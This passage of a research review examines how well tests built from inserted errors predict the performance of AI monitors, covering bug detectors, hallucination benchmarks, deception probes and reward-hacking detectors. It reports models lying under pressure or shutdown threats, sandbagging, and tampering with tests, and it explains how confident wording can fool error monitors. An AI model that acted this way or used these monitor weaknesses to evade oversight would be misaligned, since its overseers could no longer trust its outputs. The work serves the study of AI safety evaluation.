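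A likely reason is that the edits cover too few of the features that matter, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues. An editor who has to reverse a review's sentiment with as few changes as possible will often replace "dull" with "gripping". A model trained on many such pairs learns about adjectives but not sarcasm or a disappointing ending. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed larger and more varied rewrites, and in some settings sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on human edits. The variety helps in training, but in a paired test larger rewrites bring back the problem of off-target changes.

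Small edits can also mislead when a feature is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, a case that Joshi, Pan and He separated from irrelevant features in 2022. Typos are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good classifier should ignore them. The word "not" is different. It settles nothing on its own, but nobody can understand "not good" without it. Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores for how positive a phrase is:

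| | Without "not" | With "not" | Effect of "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |

The classifier handles all four phrases sensibly, but the two effects of "not" average only −0.1 because they nearly cancel, as the catalysts' effects did in the chemical experiment. A tester who tried "not" only with "good" might call the large effect a bias. The tester has to decide beforehand in which contexts the feature should matter and in which direction.

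Most of this work used models that are now obsolete, so its accuracy figures are only of historical interest. Researchers have since applied the method to reward models, as in Crome, a training method by Srivastava and colleagues. Crome's gains on rewritten inputs are small, as one would expect if its training edits cover only some of the features that matter.

### Choosing the strength of a change to test a monitor

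An experimenter who tests a monitor chooses, often without noticing, how strong each cue will be. Suppose each phrase of certainty lowers an error monitor's score by 0.10 and a wrong date raises it by 0.30. A wrong answer with one such phrase then scores 0.20 higher than a correct answer with no such phrases, but a wrong answer with five scores 0.20 lower. Two experimenters could therefore measure the same monitor correctly and reach different conclusions, one that it responds mainly to facts and the other that it responds mainly to tone.

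The strength of each change should therefore be based on real outputs. Before writing any variants, the experimenter can count the phrases of certainty in the chatbot's answers and measure how large its factual errors usually are. If most assertive answers contain one phrase and few contain more than two, the main test should add one or two. Assertive words were rare in the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, so even a single phrase may be unusual. A test with five phrases can still show what a determined attacker could achieve, but the experimenter should report it separately.

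Testing a cue at several strengths is better than testing it at one, because it shows where that cue begins to outweigh the other. In the example, three phrases of certainty exactly cancel one wrong date. That figure is more informative than calling the monitor "biased towards tone", and a developer can compare it with what the chatbot writes.

Deleting one "perhaps" from an answer is not as severe a change as deleting every date, so the changes in accuracy don't show which cue the monitor relies on more. The experimenter can have people judge the answers after each kind of deletion. If people can no longer tell which answers are wrong once the dates are gone, the monitor can be expected to fail too. A deletion can also leave an odd sentence, so it helps to compare its effect with that of deleting an irrelevant phrase of the same length.

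The conflict test for the error monitor pairs wrong facts with a tone typical of correct answers, and correct facts with a tone typical of wrong ones. In both tests, the experimenter should report which cue had more effect and how many answers of each kind the monitor classified correctly. A monitor that catches 8% of confident errors and one that catches 80% are very different safeguards, even if both respond to facts and tone in the same ratio.

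## Whether inserted errors stand in for errors that models make

Even when inserted errors have realistic wording and strengths, a monitor that catches them may miss errors that nobody inserted. Researchers ran into this problem early with automatic bug detectors, which need thousands of labelled examples of faulty code. Labelled real bugs are scarce, so researchers insert bugs into correct programs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) points out that detectors built this way often exceed 90% accuracy on inserted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their alarms are correct when they scan real software.

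Accuracy is the share of all programs that a detector classifies correctly, while precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The drop could be because programmers make different kinds of errors from the inserted ones, because the detector learned to spot traces of the editing, or because real bugs are so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

He and colleagues separated some of these causes by changing the test set in steps. They trained CuBERT, a language model for code, to find places where a program uses the wrong variable, such as a width where it needs a height. Half the training programs contained a randomly inserted bug of this type, and the rest were correct.

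| Test set | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Inserted bugs, as in training | Nearly perfect |
| Real bugs from GitHub instead of inserted ones | Precision down 7%, recall down 56% |
| The same real bugs, with much more correct code | Precision of 3% |

Recall, the share of bugs that the detector finds, fell when real bugs replaced the inserted ones, so the real bugs were harder to find. Adding correct code then left the bugs unchanged but gave the detector many more chances to raise a false alarm.

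Both test sets contained only wrong-variable errors, so the loss of recall occurred within a single type of error. One likely reason for the loss is that a random choice often inserts a variable that looks out of place, whereas programmers tend to confuse variables with similar names or roles. A detector trained on bugs from BugLab, a program that learns where to insert bugs, lost performance in much the same way.

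Inserted bugs were still useful for training. He and colleagues trained a detector first on about 147,000 of them and then on 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. Leaving out either stage made the detector worse. They evaluated the finished detectors only on real bugs.

### How rare errors reduce precision

Suppose a share π of all outputs contain an error. A monitor flags a share t of those (its recall) and a share f of the correct outputs (its false-alarm rate). Its precision is

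precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table shows what happens to a monitor with t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, which is 90% accurate when half of the outputs contain errors.

| Share of outputs with an error | Precision | False alarms per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.45% | 222 |

The monitor distinguishes errors from correct outputs equally well in every row. He et al. cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, a bug detector with 90% accuracy on a balanced test would have a precision below 0.5%, even if real bugs were as easy to find as inserted ones.

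At that rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045% for half of its alarms to be correct. A test on 500 correct answers can't confirm a rate that low, because it would produce only 0.2 false alarms on average. Deception by a model may be rarer still, in which case the false-alarm rate would have to be even lower.

AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common errors are. If one of them is worse on natural errors than on inserted ones, something other than the rarity of natural errors must be the cause. Accuracy, by contrast, can improve when errors are rare. For example, if one output in 2,000 contains an error, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.95% of the time.

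A test on reviews of scientific papers shows how much rarity can matter. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite sentences in real reviews so that they misdescribed the paper, for example by changing a number. The researchers then trained the language model Qwen3-32B to detect the altered reviews. On altered and unaltered reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the trained model had 96% precision and 85% recall.

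Lin and colleagues also had people check 1,161 authentic NeurIPS reviews, and the checkers found 20 real errors. A detector trained only on altered reviews from another conference, ICLR, caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. They present this as successful transfer. The recall is impressive, although with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval extends down to 83%. But if the false-alarm rate applies to whole reviews, the detector also flagged about 252 of the 1,141 reviews without errors, which would make its precision 20/272, or about 7%.

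Precision fell from 96% to 7% mostly because positive cases are rare among the authentic reviews. If half of the reviews in the synthetic test were altered, the detector's false-alarm rate was about 3.5%. At that rate and the same 85% recall, it would have raised 17 correct alarms and 40 false ones on the authentic reviews, for a precision of 30%. The rest of the fall comes from the higher false-alarm rate on the authentic reviews. This calculation is rough because the two detectors were trained on reviews from different conferences.

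The way Lin and colleagues selected the reviews may explain some of the extra false alarms. To avoid starting from reviews that already contained errors, they altered only those whose main points agreed with the meta-review, a summary of all the reviews of a paper. So the unaltered reviews in the synthetic test were probably more reliable than average. They also inspected flagged reviews by hand and found reviewers who had merely repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. A test set of inserted errors needs realistic correct examples as well as realistic errors.

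### Errors of the wrong kind

Researchers have also inserted errors to train programs that check summaries against the original article. A common method is to take a correct summary and swap a name, number or pronoun, or insert "not". Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined whether language models make such errors. They annotated 100 summaries that the model BART wrote of BBC articles, and 50 that ten models wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

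On the BBC articles, 60% of BART's errors added information that the article did not contain. BART probably learned to do this from its training data, since an earlier study found unsupported content in about 75% of the reference summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14% of summaries contained an error, and most of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said that two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping words seldom produces this kind of error. Almost all the inserted errors that misstated an event came from changed pronouns.

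Goyal and Durrett also tried a more realistic method. They had a model paraphrase correct summaries, took its tenth-best attempt, and treated any new information in it as an error. These errors didn't match the real ones either, and checkers trained on either kind of synthetic data did poorly on real summaries. Checkers trained on real errors in the BBC summaries also failed to transfer to the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so natural errors from one task can be a poor substitute for those in another.

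*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of inserted errors and model-made errors on the same problems. The paper describes a system that checks how language models translate planning problems, such as how many trucks to send on each route, into equations and code. Experts verified correct solutions to 484 problems. The researchers then made 1,266 faulty solutions, each with one inserted error. They also had 13 language models solve the same problems, and experts labeled the resulting 6,292 solutions. One of these model-written solutions can contain several types of error.

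| Type of error | Inserted | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective: what to maximise or minimise | 271 (21%) | 92 (4%) |
| Variables: what the plan can change | 355 (28%) | 1,126 (46%) |
| Constraints: what the plan must respect | 257 (20%) | 571 (23%) |
| Code that doesn't match the equations | 383 (30%) | 675 (27%) |

The mix of inserted errors mostly reflects which errors were easy to insert. Li and colleagues wanted 30 examples of each of 83 narrower error types. They reached that number for only 35 types and found no clean way to insert 25 of the types.

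A different mix of error types can change a detector's score even if it catches the same share of each type in both sets. If a detector caught 90% of objective errors, 40% of errors in variables and 60% of the other two types, its recall would be 61% on the inserted errors and 52% on the natural ones. Weighting each type by its natural frequency corrects for this only if inserted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to detect, which was false for the bugs with wrong variables.

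Even the natural errors depend on which models were chosen. Li and colleagues left out some stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because those models would have made too few errors on these problems. The mix of natural errors therefore comes from weaker models, and a developer who monitors a stronger one may face different errors.

### Choosing the better detector

Inserted errors might still show which of two detectors is better, even if they give the wrong recall for both. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus, which has several specialised language model agents, with a single language model that does all the checking. OptArgus scored higher on both inserted errors and natural solutions. On inserted errors, the first problem it reported was of the right broad type in 76.7% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the single model. On natural solutions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall,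 was 0.617, compared with 0.521. The scores on the two sets aren't comparable because they measure different things. This is also only one comparison, and the researchers designed both detectors.

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added noise or artificial fog, and others were natural, such as new photographs from a different source. Models that handled the synthetic changes well often did no better on the natural ones than their accuracy on standard test images predicted.

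Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) replied in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of corruptions matters. They grouped corruptions together when robustness to one tends to come with robustness to another. Test sets that covered more of these groups, and weighted them more equally, predicted natural robustness better. By that reasoning, testing an error monitor on ten kinds of changed number would be less informative than also testing it on invented sources and mixed-up events.

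Software developers have had a similar debate about mutation testing, which measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". The tests are scored by the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) examined 357 real faults in five programs and found that sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that caught the fault also caught additional mutants of the common kinds. For 17%, no kind of mutant would serve as a substitute.

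Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that much of this relationship comes from size, since a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was weak, but the sets with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. Mutants can therefore help a developer improve a set of tests, even though a small difference in mutation score is weak evidence of which set will catch more real faults.

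### Traces left by the editing

An inserted error can also be easier to detect than a natural one because the editing leaves traces. This is a concern with *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used test of whether language models can recognise hallucinations. ChatGPT was instructed to write most of the test's wrong answers, and a filter kept the difficult ones. Belikova and Rykov classify the test as synthetic, although it also includes ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled.

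Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that the way researchers built such datasets explains much of the apparent progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal states. On HaluEval, a baseline that only compares words reached an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, a dataset of natural errors, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

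The baseline is less informative than it looks. Its formula is

score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer)),

where tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. The reference is the correct answer, which a monitor in use doesn't have. If each answer's score is its similarity to the reference, a correct answer identical to the reference gets the maximum of 1 and nearly every wrong answer gets less. The baseline would then do almost perfectly even on a dataset with no traces of editing. That reading may not be right, because the baseline scored only 0.69 and 0.71 on two of the other datasets, and the formula doesn't explain how correct answers get a score. In either case, 0.98 doesn't show that someone could recognise the wrong answers by their wording alone. A text-only classifier would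 be a better check.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe a more basic problem. In their diagram of the synthetic datasets, the prompt contains both answers, one marked as correct and the other as a hallucination, so a method that reads the prompt also reads the label. This fault is in the prompt and doesn't have to affect every test on HaluEval. For example, the prompt in *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) gives a judge model one answer at a time.

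The results don't show that methods in general did much worse on natural errors than on synthetic ones, either. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58, which was already close to guessing, and only six scored above 0.85. On RAGTruth, the main table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, which contradicts the range given in the text. The other 19 methods with a result scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

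The most useful evidence in the study comes from DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. A difference in how rare errors are can't explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on that. But the new answers also contain different errors, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of having the answer text in the prompt. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because another table gives DRIFT's score on the prepared answers as 0.91, and the two tables list a different method at 0.54 and 0.97 on the same dataset.

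DRIFT also scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which the study treats as a second dataset of natural errors. But *Token-Guard* (2026) lists both HaluEval and RAGTruth among the parts of HaluBench. HaluBench therefore seems to mix synthetic and natural errors, and the score can't show that the probe works on natural ones.

*From Detection to Diagnosis* tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on both HaluEval and RAGTruth. Its accuracy was nearly the same on the two, at 83.0% and 80.2%, but its recall fell from 83.0% on HaluEval to 61.5% on RAGTruth. The recall figures appear to be averages over correct and hallucinated answers, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy stayed high because most RAGTruth answers are free of hallucinations, so a judge can do well by passing nearly everything.

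HaluEval and RAGTruth also differ in subject and task, so the difference in GPT-4.1's accuracy between them doesn't show that natural errors are harder for it to detect. Its accuracy was 90.8% on questions about COVID-19 research and 63.2% on questions about financial documents, a larger difference than the one between HaluEval and RAGTruth.

HalluPeer offers a better test for traces. A language model inserted the errors into reviews written by people, so a detector could have learned to recognise machine-written sentences. Lin and colleagues had two other language models insert errors into new test reviews. The detectors' F1 scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors weren't relying on one model's habits, though they could still have relied on habits that all three models share.

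The 20 authentic errors are evidence that the detector doesn't just look for machine-like sentences, because they came from reviews written by people. A detector that ignored content and looked only for such sentences should have flagged these reviews about as often as reviews without errors, or 22.1% of the time. Its chance of catching all 20, as this detector did, would have been less than one in a trillion. This is strong evidence that the detector responds to something about real errors. But it only shows transfer to errors by human reviewers, and a model that writes reviews may make different ones.

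### Uncertain labels on real errors

A detector can also appear to do worse on real errors because people mislabel them. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) is about models that sharpen low-quality brain scans and sometimes add structures that aren't there. The researchers used the same image generator to produce error-free restored scans and ones with errors in small patches. Some errors contradicted the original scan, while others were consistent with it but still wrong. Two experts who tried to pick out the images with errors were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the editing left no obvious traces.

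A detector trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.91 for errors that contradicted the scan and 0.77 for those that didn't. On 300 real outputs from three other restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73. If most real errors don't contradict the scan, performance fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. The change of restoration model may also account for some of the drop.

Some of the remaining gap may come from mistakes in the labels for real outputs, a problem that inserted errors largely avoid. When two experts marked the errors in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 after correcting for chance. The test on real outputs only required labelers to judge whether an image contained an error, which is easier, but their labels were probably still imperfect. In a balanced test set where a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74.

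Kim and colleagues also developed a measure called SHAFE, which detects errors by comparing a restored image with the true one. They built three versions, each based on a different image recognition model. The table shows the AUROC of each version.

| Version of SHAFE | Inserted errors that contradict the scan | Inserted errors consistent with the scan | Real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
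| MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The three versions' ranking on inserted errors that contradict the scan is the reverse of their ranking on real errors. Someone who used those inserted errors to choose a version would have picked ResNet50, which did little better than guessing on real outputs. Mislabelled images can't easily explain the reversal, because all three versions were tested on the same images and labels. Inserted errors consistent with the scan would have been a better guide, because ResNet50 scored lowest on them, but the three scores were too close to identify DINOv3 as the best.

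## Testing detectors of deception and reward hacking

Deception detectors are hard to test by editing text, because the same words can be a lie or a mistake. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987" is a lie if the model believes the wall fell in 1989 and is trying to mislead the reader, but a mistake if the model believes the wall fell in 1987.

Testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task, is easier to label because it often leaves evidence, such as a deleted test.

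### False statements that may not be deception

Smith and colleagues want detectors to catch deception that is meant to influence what someone believes, such as a poker player's bluff. An opossum that plays dead whenever it feels threatened also misleads predators, but it may be acting only on reflex. The researchers doubt that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is deceptive in the poker player's sense. Such a model has probably learned to respond to a name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

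Role-play causes a different problem, because a model playing a character can say false things without deceiving anyone, as an actor does. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the prompt makes the model a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its character's rigid posture and racing pulse, so it may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

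To check this, Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three of the four found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because the question itself may have made the models suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts.

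The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Asking Gemini to stop role-playing didn't bring back its usual identity, although the same request almost always worked after a MASK prompt. The request also worked when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen". Researchers often record a model's answer in a neutral setting, then count a contradictory answer in another setting as a lie. If the prompt in the second setting has changed the model's belief, that answer is honest and the label is wrong.

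### Changing the scenario instead of the text

One way to tell a reflex from a strategy is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

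A similar test is possible with a scenario that many studies of deception use. The model plays a stock trader, receives an illegal insider tip and later reports to a manager. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on the tip and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. He therefore compares two kinds of false report:

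| What the model did | Reports a trade | Denies a trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traded on the tip | True | False, and protects the gains |
| Did not trade | False, with no advantage | True |

The comparison can be written as a difference between two rates:

P(denies | traded) − P(reports a trade | did not trade).

For the coin-flipping system, the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that falsely denies 40% of its trades and falsely reports a trade in 5% of the other runs would have a difference of 0.35. But a model that denies everything out of habit would have a difference of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value, so this comparison alone can't rule out habitual denial.

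The experimenter can rule out a habit of denial by also varying what the manager knows. If the manager already has a record of the trade, a denial can't mislead, so a model that lies strategically should deny less often, while a model that denies out of habit should deny just as often. Shkolnikov tested two families of open models in guessing games and stock-trading scenarios. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer. He measured that preference by the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, because random sampling can produce an answer to which the model assigned a low probability.

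Scenario changes have off-target effects, just as text edits do. Telling the model that the manager has a record may also make the story less believable, or suggest that the company tolerates such trades. Dafoe and colleagues had the same problem with the word "democracy". Smith and colleagues consider such tests necessary but hard to interpret, because a new scenario may not only give a model a reason to deceive but also change its beliefs or prompt it to role-play.

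They also assess five ways around the labelling problems:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect any statement the model believes to be false | Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Deception without a written plan counts as honest |
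| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a known belief | Researchers know what they tried to teach it | The model may learn a reflex or not acquire the belief |
| Study realistic tasks | A model's actions can reveal its beliefs | Many explanations may fit the same behaviour |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalizes | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

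Smith and colleagues expect all five to be useful but none to be sufficient. They were optimistic about fine-tuning when they started the project, but concluded that checking whether a fine-tuned model holds a belief is about as hard as checking any other model. In an appendix, they suggest using games in which lying helps a player win. If two equally good players compete and only one has a lie detector, that player should win more than half the games if the detector works. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual statements. But in a game where one side usually has to lie, the detector might only learn to recognise which side a player is on.

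### Favourable results for probes

The best-known deception probes did very well, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained them on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that the training data came from models instructed to be honest or deceptive, while the tests included situations in which a model deceived without such an instruction. One was the insider trading scenario, and another, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a safety evaluation.

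Synthetic training data also worked well for a related task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its early examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first, then write messages about each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could classify too easily. On six other datasets, the probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91.

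Five of those six test sets were natural and one was synthetic. GPT-4o labelled them all, and the researchers discarded the cases it found ambiguous, so the result applies to fairly clear cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model tested caught 55% but used far more computing power. Some words still misled the probe. For example, it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency".

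The labelling problems for deception hardly affect this probe. Whether a conversation could have serious consequences depends mostly on what it says, so people can check GPT-4o's label by reading the conversation, which they can't do for a label of "intends to deceive". McKenzie and colleagues checked part of the data this way and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o.

### What the labelling problems do to a high AUROC

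Smith and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the deception probe study, apply the role-play objection to its insider trading test. The prompt tells the model that it is a trading bot called Alpha and gives it an elaborate persona, so the probe may be detecting that the model is playing a deceptive character. Smith and colleagues say these tests can't show that such a probe works on strategic deception, but they don't predict that it would fail. Although the probe clearly separates the two sets of transcripts, the tests lack construct validity.

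A simple calculation shows how little the AUROC may reveal. Suppose a share q of the cases labelled deceptive are strategic and the rest are role-play, and the detector compares both with the same honest cases. Then

AUROC = q × (AUROC on strategic cases) + (1 − q) × (AUROC on role-play).

Suppose 2% of the deceptive cases are strategic and the rest are role-play. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 on role-play and 0.5 on strategic cases, which is no better than guessing, would have an overall AUROC of 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.989. That is within the published range, although the detector would be useless for its main purpose.

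Later results suggest the high scores also depend on the model and the method. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on the role-play data from the 2025 study, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Before any attempt to improve it, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on one part of the insider trading scenario, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging.

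*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, reports a probe that detects falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. The test transcripts came from Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. A high AUROC is therefore possible using only what GLM can work out from the text, without access to the internal state of the model that wrote the falsehood.

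### Lies in a model's own words

Detectors may generalize poorly because researchers trained them on lies from scripts or other models, which may differ from a model's own lies. In the Anthropic blog post *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this by collecting elicited failures, in this case lies that open models had produced themselves. They used 12 settings, including threats to shut the model down, pressure to protect an employer's reputation and users who insisted on a wrong answer. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

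The original method looked for lies by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, asking it again under pressure and checking for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. In one category, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Adding a hint to a question sometimes changes a model's answer at random. If these random changes went toward the hint as often as against it, the original method would count half of them as lies.

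The researchers then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" after a transcript. They trained each detector on half of the lie types. On those types its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples.

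Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect role-play or false explanations of the model's own reasoning. Training on the model's own lies was therefore not enough for a detector to recognise deception in general, though it may still be better than training on scripted lies.

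Systematic labelling errors are a more plausible cause of the gap than random ones, which would also lower the score on the trained types. If the labels count every change of answer towards the user's opinion as a lie, a detector can score highly by recognising agreement with the user, which won't help it detect other lies.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest this explanation along with two others. A prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, in which case the detector learned to recognise a change of context. Or a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In one setting, the examples taught the model to choose answers marked with a star, and it later justified a starred answer without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star, the model isn't concealing anything, and fine-tuning can't teach it to mention the star. The results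 fit all three explanations.

The much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. This is encouraging for monitors that read transcripts, but the labels came from GPT-5, and two large language models may agree about which transcripts look like lies without either detecting an intention to deceive.

### Shortcuts in code

Reward hacking avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can define it by what the model does. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns. In some runs it could edit its solution and the test file, and in others the tests were read-only. The model took a shortcut if it weakened the tests, printed the expected answers or added special code for the visible examples. GPT-5.4 labelled the final files. A person audited 305 of the runs with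 help from a language model and agreed with 97% of the labels.

Even here, the definition of the target made a large difference. A model may delete a failing test and still fail another one. When tests were editable, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data succeeded, meaning they passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Detectors trained to recognise successful shortcuts therefore had the other 97% labelled as clean. Jiang and colleagues trained three activation-based detectors this way, and the detectors' AUROCs for recognising any attempted shortcut ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. The same detectors scored 0.96 to 0.998 when trained on all attempts.

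To get enough shortcuts, the researchers told the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The best detector that needed no extra run of the language model had an average AUROC of 0.997 on new problems. This average compares only solutions to the same problem, so a detector can't do well merely by identifying problems that invite shortcuts. The same detectors, unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 on two more sets of runs made without the permissive wording.

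That range covers two different sets of runs. In the runs with read-only tests, the researchers removed both the phrase about using any means and a sentence saying that hard-coded answers would count as success. In the runs where the model could edit the tests, they removed only the phrase. The table shows how often the model took a shortcut.

| | Permissive prompt | Neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
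| Read-only tests | 21.6% of 25,352 runs | 0.9% of 4,000 runs |
| Editable tests | 16.3% of 15,200 runs | 19.5% of 3,040 runs |

Removing the permission nearly eliminated shortcuts when the tests were read-only but not when they were editable, so being able to edit the tests seems to have been enough to prompt the behaviour. The paper's statement that shortcuts are rare without a permissive prompt therefore holds only for the read-only runs. Those runs are the closest to natural failures, but they contain only 37 shortcuts, on 10 problems. Most of the evidence that the detectors still work comes from the 593 shortcuts in the other set, which the model took while it had permission to change the tests.

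The primary activation-based detector still did well on the 37 shortcuts. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main test, it caught 27 of them and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs. The 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 57% to 85%, and it should be wider because several shortcuts came from the same problem. On the editable tests, the detector caught 82% of the shortcuts, but its false-alarm rate was 3.0% instead of the intended 1%, so a threshold's false-alarm rate can change even when AUROC is stable.

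Jiang and colleagues also tested the detectors on the model and kinds of shortcut used in training. When they left test tampering out of the training examples, the primary detector's AUROC on it fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Leaving out either hard-coded answers or special code made almost no difference, perhaps because the two resemble each other. In a different programming environment, the primary detector scored only 0.63, while an alternative that had done slightly worse in the main test scored 0.92. This was a severe test because the new transcripts came from another model, but it shows that the best detector in one environment may not be the best in another.

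### A gap with several possible causes

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking into one benchmark. They tested six language models as judges on 5,021 responses from six of these datasets. The best judge had an overall AUROC of 0.962, but results varied between datasets. Two of the six, MALT and TRACE, consist of agentic runs, in which a model uses tools over many turns. For the five judges with complete results, the table compares accuracy on these two datasets with accuracy on the other four.

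| Judge model | Other sources | MALT and TRACE | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 points |

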